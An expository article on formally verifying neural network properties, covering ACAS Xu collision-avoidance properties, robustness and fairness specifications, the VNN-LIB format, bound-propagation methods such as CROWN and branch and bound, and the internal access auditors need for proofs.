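# Proving that a neural network always or never makes a given decision, and the access to its internals that such a proof needs

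## What it means to prove that a decision always or never occurs

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained neural network has or lacks some property. Many of these properties are about decisions the network should always or never make. For example, a collision-avoidance network on an aircraft should never output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is flying straight towards it, and a network that reads road signs should always recognise a stop sign, even one with a little dirt on it. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification programs at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

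### A network as a fixed function

Once training is over, a network is a function: a list of numbers goes in and a list of numbers comes out. For a picture, the input is the brightness of each pixel. For the aircraft system, which goes by the name ACAS Xu, it is five measurements such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds. Between input and output lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, adds further constants, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the results. A common choice for that step is the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The constants are the network's weights, and training fixes them. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from about the smallest network there could be, with one input and one output:

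f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

Its weights are 2 and 1. Networks in real use have the same build and vastly more constants.

A decision is a condition on the network's output. A network that sorts pictures produces one score per label, and its decision is the label with the highest score. The rule can also pick the lowest score, as in ACAS Xu, which has five scores, one for each piece of advice to the pilot. In either case the function is fixed, so the same input leads to the same scores and the same decision. Whether the network always makes a given decision therefore has a definite answer, whether or not anyone can find it.

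### One form for "always" and "never"

The survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, puts the general form of a property in one line:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y

Let X be the situation, a set of inputs described by mathematical constraints, and let D be the set of outputs that count as the decision. The network always makes the decision in X if its output f(x) is in D for every x in X, and never makes it if f(x) is outside D for every x in X. Both claims have the form "f(x) is in Y for every x in X", where the set of outputs Y is D for "always" and the complement of D for "never".

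The aircraft requirement is a "never" claim of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated nine properties. In the third, X is the set of inputs for which the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and Y is the set of all outputs in which "clear of conflict" is not the winning advice.

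If a network brakes for some inputs in X and not for others, "it always brakes" and "it never brakes" are both false, so disproving one claim does not prove the other. An input disproves "the label is always *stop*" if at least one other label scores as high as *stop* or higher, but it disproves "the label is never *stop*" only if *stop* scores higher than every other label.

### Proof against test

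Suppose someone claims that the same small network's output f(x) is at most 2.9 for every x between 0 and 1. A tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The outputs range from 1 to 2.8, so every test passes. But the single input x = 0.96 disproves the claim, because f(0.96) = 2.92. Even a million tests at points below 0.95 would have missed this. An input that belongs to the situation but for which the property fails is called a counterexample.

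If we raise the limit to 3, the claim becomes true, and we can prove it. Since 2x + 1 increases with x, its largest value between 0 and 1 is at x = 1, where it equals 3. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and it uses the formula. Someone who had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs, however many, could not have written it, because other functions match f at all those points but exceed 3 somewhere between them.

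Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal faults but can never show that there are none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. If X holds only a handful of inputs, trying each of them is a proof, but even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows more than 10^1,800 different inputs.

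Violations can be so rare that even a diligent tester misses them. The 2026 competition included networks whose makers had planted counterexamples where the standard search methods have trouble finding them.

Tests do support a weaker claim. If a million inputs drawn at random all pass, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three in a million inputs *drawn in the same way* would fail, which is enough for many purposes. Much auditing of AI systems also accepts approximate answers. For example, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors who used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the difference between a network's average predictions for two groups of people, and scored them by the size of their error. A close estimate is a success in that setting, but a single exception makes a "never" claim false, and someone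 who chooses inputs with care may find one that random draws missed.

A counterexample is also easy to check, because anyone who can run the network can feed it the input and look at the output. The competition relies on this when two programs disagree. The program that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves. They have no comparably simple check for the opposite verdict, since they generally do not know the true answer beforehand. Ladner and colleagues consider it a longer-term goal to require programs to produce proofs that others can check.

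### Sound, complete, and three verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, usually with a time limit, and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or unknown. A refutation should come with a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The definition of completeness should also specify that the verifier has enough time.

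Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for counterexamples becomes complete if it answers "proved" whenever it finds none, because a true property has no counterexamples. That program only does ordinary testing, so it is not sound. Soundness matters more to someone who has to rely on the verdict, because an unsound verifier can give false assurance, while an incomplete one sometimes gives no answer.

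A verifier may return "unknown" for two reasons. Some verifiers gain speed by computing a set of possible outputs that is larger than the true one, and if the larger set extends outside Y, they cannot determine whether the true set does too. Complete verifiers avoid this problem but can run out of time. On six image networks trained to be easy to verify, the program that later won the 2026 competition left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

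Even if a method is sound, the program that implements it may have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet 8 of the 13 programs in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 such answers, whereas the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one and settled 3,164 properties. These counts include only the errors that were detected. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that when one verifier reports that a property holds and no other can refute it, it is hard to tell whether the report is correct.

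### What a property check is not

An explanation of a single decision usually does not establish what the network will decide on other inputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 8 that a network has read correctly. For each digit, a common explanation method colours the pixels that counted for it red and those that counted against it blue. This may help a person understand why the network read this image as an 8, but it gives no assurance about the next image. A property check covers every image in the situation and need not give a reason that a person would recognise as an explanation. Some methods look for a set of input features that guarantees the decision whatever values the remaining features take, and an explanation of that sort is also a proved property.

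Accuracy, the share of test examples that a network gets right, is different again, because a network with high accuracy can still fail on inputs very close to those examples. One of the six image networks labelled 83.54 percent of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.04 percent of the test pictures that the label would stay correct under every change of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Conversely, a network that outputs "stop" for every input satisfies any property of the form "always *stop*" but would be useless for driving a car. Proving one property therefore does not certify the network as a whole. In most cases no proof could, because there is no full definition of correctness to prove a network against. Albarghouthi points out, for example, that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly.

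### Who checks, and what they can see

In this field, "external" can describe either the method of checking a network or the person who checks it. A verifier is an external method because it is a program separate from the network, whereas asking a chatbot whether it would ever give a certain answer only produces more output from the same network. An external checker is someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or a customer. An external method doesn't require an external checker, since a developer's engineers can run a verifier on their own network.

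The word "verification" is ambiguous in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for third-party verification of AI companies' safety claims by auditors who study non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff. Verification in this sense could include a mathematical proof but doesn't have to.

What a checker can do depends on their access to the network. Query access, or black-box access, lets them only send inputs and see outputs. Access to the weights means having the numbers that training fixed, which together with the network's structure determine its decisions. Access to source code means having the human-readable programs that train the network, run it, and prepare its inputs and outputs. Many authors call a view of the inside "white-box" access, but they draw the boundary in different places, so it is safer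 to say "weights" or "source code" directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts weights as white-box and puts source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with training data and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines its categories by what an investigator can obtain, because an investigator's role does not determine their access. In practice, though, its white-box investigator is typically the network's owner, and its black-box investigator is typically an outside regulator or incident team. Outside investigators, who have the most reason to want an independent proof, therefore tend to have the least access.

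Stating a property requires little access. In the format that the competition uses, the property and the network are in separate files, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, insist that the property should constrain only the mathematical function and not the internal details of the network file. An outside checker who knows what the inputs and outputs stand for could write a property. But Dijkstra held that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as the mechanism remains a black box. Applied to networks, his claim implies that an outside checker who wants a proof rather than an estimate needs access to the internals.

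Companies have reasons, including trade secrets and privacy, to resist the claim that such a proof needs access to a network's internals. Casper and colleagues report that while lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this assertion unsubstantiated. Even if it is true, a proof could still need access to internals, because Google was speaking of performance, which testers can estimate from outputs, and of source code, which may not be the part of the internals that a proof requires.

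## Stating the situation and the decision exactly

A verifier proves the property as written, which can differ from the one its writer had in mind. If the written situation omits a dangerous case, even a correct proof won't cover it. Someone first has to turn a sentence such as "never output 'clear of conflict' while another aircraft is flying straight towards you" into numbers. This is easy to do for some systems, though also easy to get slightly wrong, and for others nobody knows how to do it.

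### From English to inequalities

ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored neural networks that do the same job in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks and the properties that researchers have checked on them since.

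The five pieces of advice are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, and the scores depend on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of 45 networks computes the scores. That network takes the other five quantities as inputs.

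*Reluplex* defines ten properties, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count. Property 3 is the one that forbids "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft (the "intruder") is directly ahead and approaching. These are the limits that define the situation:

| Input | Limits in property 3 | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
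| θ, direction in which the intruder lies | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| ψ, the intruder's heading relative to one's own | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of exactly opposite |
| v_own, one's own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 1,080 km/h |
| v_int, the intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 1,050 km/h |

For every input within these limits, at least one other piece of advice must score lower than "clear of conflict":

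y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

The verifier, also called Reluplex, proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies. The researchers left out the three networks that handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute, presumably because repeating that advice can be reasonable there.

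The inequalities cover far fewer situations than the English sentence. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they were at the same height they would meet in less than a second. The proof does not cover the same encounter five seconds earlier, when a turn would help more, or an intruder 1,400 feet away. Angles run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings slightly to one side of exactly opposite but excludes the equally dangerous headings on the other side, whose values are just above −π.

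Other properties have conditions that their English versions don't mention. In English, property 6 is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is "sufficiently far away". The inequalities require a distance of at least 12,000 feet, but they also require the intruder to be at least 40 degrees off one's own heading and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. In property 10, "far away" means at least 36,000 feet. Anyone who relies on a proof should read the inequalities as well as the summary.

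A property can also be too strict. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex refuted this for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Reluplex also refuted property 8 on the one network it concerns. That counterexample revealed an inconsistency with the lookup table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. The verifier reported a violation in both cases, and people had to work out whether the network or the property was wrong.

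### Other common kinds of property

Most work in the field is on local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the decision. If x is that input, the property is:

for all x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then the decision for x′ is the same as for x

Here i runs over the numbers in the input, and δ is the largest change allowed to any of them. *Reluplex* tests this property at five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the verifier found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 but proved the property for δ = 0.025. At another, the property held for δ = 0.1. Such a proof doesn't show that the decision is right, because a network that misreads a picture of a stop sign, and misreads every slightly altered version in the same way, is still robust at that picture.

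When the output is a quantity instead of a label, the requirement is that it changes by at most ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe an example from the aerospace company Collins. The networks in this benchmark use several hundred sensor readings taken over time to predict how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing, will last. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list three kinds of property for these networks, including robustness, for which between 2 and 16 readings may change by 5 to 40 percent while the others stay fixed.

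The second kind is monotonicity. It means that if certain inputs go up, the output may move in only one direction. Suppose that higher readings from some group of sensors indicate more wear. The predicted life should then not increase when those readings do:

for all x′: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for the wear sensors and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the rest, then f(x′) ≤ f(x)

The Collins properties again start from a recorded input x and cover shifts of 5 to 20 percent. A network can be robust without being monotonic, for example if its prediction rises slightly as the part wears out.

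The third kind, "if-then", gives a range for each input and a range for the output:

for all x: if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d

An engineer might require the predicted life to be above some minimum whenever all readings are in the range for a new bearing. Widening the input ranges makes the property stronger and usually harder to prove.

Fairness can be a property of this general form too. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe individual fairness as the requirement that similar people get similar outputs. The difficulty lies in the word "similar", and the simplest way to make it exact is to compare people who differ only in a protected feature such as sex:

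for all x, x′: if x and x′ differ only in the protected feature, then the decision for x′ is the same as for x

For a network that decides on loans, a counterexample would be two applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, only one of which the network approves. This version of fairness is exact, but a network could satisfy it and still disadvantage women through another input that correlates with sex. Group fairness, which requires decisions to match the make-up of a population, does not fit this form because it concerns proportions. It depends on how common each kind of applicant is, so no single applicant or pair could disprove it.

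### One neighbourhood or a whole region

The formulas for robustness and monotonicity contain a fixed input x, so they cover only its neighbourhood. A verifier that proves robustness at 10,000 test pictures has proved 10,000 separate statements, none of which necessarily applies to a new picture. The percentage of "verified" pictures in competition results is the share of such statements that were proved. Property 3 of ACAS Xu, in contrast, covers every encounter within its limits, whether or not anyone has recorded one like it. Property 7, the broadest, forbids strong turns at one large vertical separation for every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full range of speeds, but Reluplex ran out of time trying to verify it.

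Extending robustness to a whole region, by letting x vary as well, requires a definition that allows some nearby inputs to get different labels. If a network makes two different decisions in a connected region, inputs on either side of the boundary between them can be arbitrarily close together, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could label all nearby inputs alike. *Reluplex* therefore defines global robustness through the scores, requiring that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each score differs by at most ε. To check this, the researchers place two copies of the network side by side and give each its own input. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another solution, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates a change of decision for inputs near the boundary.

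### Situations that nobody can write down

A rough description of the situation is sometimes good enough. Suppose an input stands for "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, because listing the two values separately requires more computation, and much more as the number of possible values grows. The range includes meaningless values such as 0.97, but it also includes 0 and 1, so a proof still covers every input that can occur. The disadvantage is that a counterexample at 0.97 is worthless. If the description instead leaves out some inputs that can occur, any counterexample is genuine, but a proof doesn't cover the missing inputs.

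Writing "if a pedestrian is in view, the car brakes" as a property would require constraints on pixel values that hold for pictures with a pedestrian and fail for pictures without one. Nobody has such constraints, which is a large part of why people train a network for the task. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to mathematically model the range of real images that a system might meet. If the property covered every possible picture, it would also require the car to brake on empty roads, where it should not. A second network could pick out the pictures with pedestrians, but its mistakes would then become part of the property.

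The usual fallback is to prove robustness around known pictures, which covers little besides pixel noise. A pedestrian taking one step to the left or a cloud moving in front of the sun changes many pixels by a large amount.

#### Letting a generator define the images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to avoid pixels. They studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on its wing, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the picture that belongs to a given position. The generator takes four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two extra numbers for other variation, such as how visible the dashes on the centre line are. Then they joined the two networks into one:

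h(s, z) = f(G(s, z))

Here s is the position and heading, z is the two extra numbers, G is the generator and f is the steering network. The combined network h has only four inputs, so "on the runway and at most 10 degrees off course" becomes a set of ranges, as in ACAS Xu. The researchers combined bounds on the steering with a model of how the aircraft moves, and proved that an aircraft starting in this situation will be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there.

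The proof covers only pictures that G can produce. One of the generators they trained seemed to produce only views between the dashes, never the dashes, and a proof based on it would have missed a large part of the runway. They therefore measured how far each of the 10,000 training pictures was from the nearest picture that the generator could make. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is reassuring, but the check covers only the training pictures, which came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day for future work.

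A generator can also produce pictures that no camera would take, and these can lead to meaningless counterexamples. Katz and colleagues saw artefacts when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applied the approach to emergency braking as well as taxiing, using a more precise method to follow the system over several steps. The competition has included a related generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. Someone could build a similar generator for pedestrians, but a proof using it would cover only the pedestrians it can draw.

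#### Boxes around sentences

A small change to text is hard even to define, because no sentence lies halfway between two others. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, based on *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), therefore represents sentences as points. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, since recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other is to recognise medical questions, to which a chatbot might give harmful answers.

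The makers of the benchmark take a sentence that the network should recognise and produce variants of it, with typing errors, changed words and complete rephrasings. A language model converts each variant into 30 numbers, that is, into a point in a 30-dimensional space. They then draw the smallest box that contains all these points. The property is that a small network, which sorts points into two classes, puts every point v in the box into the positive class:

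for all v: if lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, 30, then f_positive(v) > f_negative(v)

The competition uses 1,080 such boxes. A proof covers infinitely many points, but Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to valid sentences. The other points do no harm to the proof, but a user may word the question in a way that falls outside every box, where the proof doesn't apply. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. In their experiments, boxes built from variants of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than boxes of a fixed size around a single point.

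The opposite mistake, including a sentence that doesn't belong in the box, is worse. When the researchers asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the box contains this rephrasing, a successful proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. People can't easily check a box for such sentences, because there is no way to convert an arbitrary point back into a sentence. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers or the chatbot that has to give the honest answer.

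### What the two files record

A verifier reads two files, one for the network and one for the property. The network file is in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. It contains the weights and a graph of standard operations, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. The property file is in the VNN-LIB format. It declares the network's inputs and outputs, with their dimensions and number types in the newest version, and then lists constraints on them.

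These constraints describe a counterexample and not the property itself. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, with X[0] as the distance and Y[0] as the score of "clear of conflict", the file would contain lines like these:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
...
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

An input that satisfies every line is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. The author of the file has to write the property in this reversed form by hand. The author must also know how the system scales its measurements before they reach the network, because the limits in the file have to be on the same scale.

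Mistakes in these files can be hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line as a formula but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, because the file lists each of the 792 inputs separately. Two research languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let people write something close to the formula and generate the long file from it. The first version of VNN-LIB also didn't define exactly what a file means, and according to Roy and colleagues, verifiers ended up with incompatible variants.

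Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that gives each file a precise meaning and allows several networks in one property. A property with two copies of the same network can express global robustness, or monotonicity over a whole region. The new version can also constrain intermediate values in a network, but whoever writes the property has to know their names in the ONNX file. The property file does not specify which ONNX file it belongs to, so it can be run unchanged on a retrained network. A record of a proof therefore has to identify both files, and Roy and colleagues recommend also recording the versions of both formats.

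## How a verifier computes a proof from the weights

The proof about f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) relied on the output never falling as the input rises. Most networks rise in some places and fall in others, so a verifier needs rules that it can apply mechanically to any set of weights. The basic rules are simple enough to carry out by hand. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

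z = x₁ − x₂

y = 1.5 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

This network has two hidden neurons. The first multiplies the two inputs by the weights 1 and −1, so it receives their difference, z. The second uses the weights −1 and 1, so it receives −z. The output layer multiplies both ReLU results by −1 and adds them to 1.5 to give y. If a car brakes whenever y is above 0, "it always brakes" means that y > 0 for every pair of inputs.

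The property is true. For any input, one of the two ReLUs outputs zero and the other outputs the gap between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1, so y never falls below 0.5. A person can see this quickly, but a verifier has to prove it using rules that would also work on a network with a million neurons.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the rule that needs the least computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses it as its example of an incomplete method. It gives every number the network computes a lower and an upper limit, starting from the limits on the inputs. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit of its input, then adds the results. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases,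 so the verifier can apply the ReLU to both limits.

In the example, z lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and so does −z, so both ReLU results lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 1.5. Since −0.5 is below 0, the verdict is "unknown".

Every limit in this calculation is valid, but ReLU(z) equals 1 only when z = 1, and ReLU(−z) equals 1 only when z = −1. The intervals don't record this connection, so the calculation allows both to equal 1 at once. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that intervals give the best possible limits for the first layer if the inputs vary independently. The loss of precision begins in the second layer, where the numbers being added depend on the same inputs, and it tends to grow with depth.

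Even this crude method uses every weight in the network, because each weight's sign determines which limit to take, and that limit is then multiplied by the weight.

### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Better methods express the limits in terms of the inputs, so that connected quantities can cancel. The obstacle is the ReLU, whose graph has a bend at zero. If the verifier already has limits l and u on a neuron's input v, there are three cases. When l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the result is v. When u ≤ 0, the result is 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive does the bend matter, and researchers call such a neuron unstable. For an unstable neuron the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

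α·v ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Both neurons in the example are unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (v + 1)/2. This gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) ≤ (−z + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these inequalities, z cancels, and the two ReLU terms sum to at most 1. So y ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, a bound that proves the property and is exact in this case.

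#### The backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into an algorithm for networks of any depth, CROWN. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. Write W⁽ᵏ⁾ for the table of multipliers in layer k and b⁽ᵏ⁾ for the constants that the layer adds, so that

v⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ and h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(v⁽ᵏ⁾)

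where h⁽⁰⁾ is the input x and the last layer, m, has no ReLU. Throughout the calculation the verifier maintains a row of coefficients A and a constant d. The steps below follow the description by Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, turned round to give a lower bound.

1. **Start at the output.** Set A = W⁽ᵐ⁾ and d = b⁽ᵐ⁾. This reads the weights of the last layer. In the example, A = (−1, −1) and d = 1.5.
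2. **Go back through the ReLUs.** Where an entry of A is positive, replace the ReLU by its lower line, and where it is negative, by its upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. With s for the slopes of the lines, t for the constant terms of the upper lines, and A₊ and A₋ for the positive and negative entries of A, the update is

   d ← d + A₋t_upper, then A ← A₊·diag(s_lower) + A₋·diag(s_upper)

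   This reads no new weights, but the lines depend on l and u, which the verifier computed from the weights of earlier layers. In the example, d becomes 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and A becomes (−0.5, −0.5).
3. **Go back through the weighted sums.** Substitute the definition of v⁽ᵏ⁾:

   d ← d + A·b⁽ᵏ⁾, then A ← A·W⁽ᵏ⁾

This step reads all the weights of layer k. In the example, the coefficient of x₁ becomes −0.5·1 + −0.5·(−1) = 0, and that of x₂ is also 0.
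4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the input.** This guarantees that f(x) ≥ Ax + d throughout the situation. Ax + d is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. In the example, both coefficients are 0, so the bound is 0.5 whatever the inputs are.

If one layer's weights were missing, the calculation would stop at step 3.

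The verifier finds the limits l and u with the same procedure. For the neurons of layer 5, for example, it treats those neurons as outputs and works back to the input. It does this for each layer in order, starting with the first. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows in proportion to m²n³, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to compute a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

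The same method works for properties that compare scores. To prove that *stop* always scores higher than *yield*, the verifier subtracts the weights for *yield* from the weights for *stop* in the last layer. The new output is the difference between the two scores, and the verifier must prove that it stays above 0. To prove that *stop* always has the highest score, the verifier needs one such bound for each other label.

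The method also works for tanh and sigmoid, the S-shaped functions that some networks use instead of ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues enclose each curve between tangents and lines through its endpoints, and the rest of the backward pass is unchanged.

Some verifiers instead work forwards, carrying a set of possible values from layer to layer. Kaulen and colleagues list several that use zonotopes. A zonotope is a set that can describe many neurons using the same few unknowns, so it too records that z and −z move in opposite directions.

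#### Choosing the slopes

The lower bound on y used only upper lines, so α played no part in it. An upper bound is different. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2. The verifier now needs lower lines for the two ReLUs, with slopes α₁ and α₂:

y ≤ 1.5 − α₁z − α₂(−z) = 1.5 − (α₁ − α₂)z

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is y ≤ 2.5, which is looser than the plain interval bound and does not prove the property. With equal slopes, z cancels again and the bound is y ≤ 1.5, which is enough to prove it.

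CROWN sets each slope to 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU at each neuron, but it may not give the tightest final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten that bound, much as one trains a network. This method became known as α-CROWN. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time.

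### Splitting the problem into cases

Straight lines often leave a gap that no choice of slopes closes. The verifier can then divide the situation into cases and bound each one separately. In the example, splitting at z = 0 lets even plain intervals prove the property. If z lies between 0 and 1, then −z is never positive, so the second ReLU gives 0 and y is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The same argument works if z lies between −1 and 0, and the two cases cover every possible z, so the property holds.

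Splitting can also disprove a claim. Suppose the claim is that y is always above 0.6. The straight-line lower bound of 0.5 can't settle this, because the true minimum might be higher. When z ≥ 0, both ReLUs are fixed, so y is exactly 1.5 − z. Its smallest value in this case is 0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and this input refutes the claim.

Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole situation. It takes a case from the list and computes bounds. If the lower bound is high enough, it closes the case. If it finds a counterexample, it stops and reports a refutation. Otherwise it splits the case in two and puts both halves on the list. When the list is empty, the property is proved. Verifiers usually also search for counterexamples directly. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, begins by running a fixed number of simulations.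 Others compute the network's gradient from the weights and follow it towards inputs with a worse score.

The verifier can split a case in two ways. It can halve the range of an input, which suits ACAS Xu with its five inputs but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. Or it can choose an unstable neuron and consider the inputs that make it active separately from those that leave it at zero. Once a case has no unstable neurons, the network is linear there, and its minimum occurs at an actual input. Splitting on neurons must end because a network has finitely many ReLUs.

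#### Making use of the split

Splitting a neuron at z = 0 settles both neurons, but a program that runs the backward pass separately for each neuron does not automatically detect this. From the limits on x₁ and x₂ alone, it still finds that the second neuron's input, −z, ranges from −1 to 1, even in the case z ≥ 0. Plain intervals computed that way would give −0.5 again.

Xu and colleagues showed that the problem is worse than lost precision. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, so no input satisfies them all. Bound propagation may still return a low bound for such an empty case, and once every neuron has been split, the verifier has no splits left to try. Branch and bound with this kind of bounding is therefore incomplete, although some earlier work had assumed otherwise. Xu and colleagues fixed this by calling a slower solver, only where needed, to check whether a case contained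 any inputs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to build the split into the backward pass itself. They multiply the split condition by an adjustable number β ≥ 0 and add it to the bound. In the case z ≥ 0, adding βz to a quantity can only raise it, so for the second neuron's input

−z ≤ −z + βz = (β − 1)z

The right-hand side is an upper bound for any β, and the verifier can take its maximum over *all* allowed inputs without enforcing the split. With β = 0 the maximum is 1, as before. With β = 1 it is 0, which shows that the second neuron is inactive.

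The same method detects contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and another requires x₂ − x₁ − 0.1 ≥ 0, which can't both be true. To compute a lower bound, the verifier subtracts β times the left side of each condition. The inputs cancel, leaving an extra +0.1β. The verifier can therefore raise the lower bound without limit by increasing β, which indicates that the case contains no inputs and can be closed.

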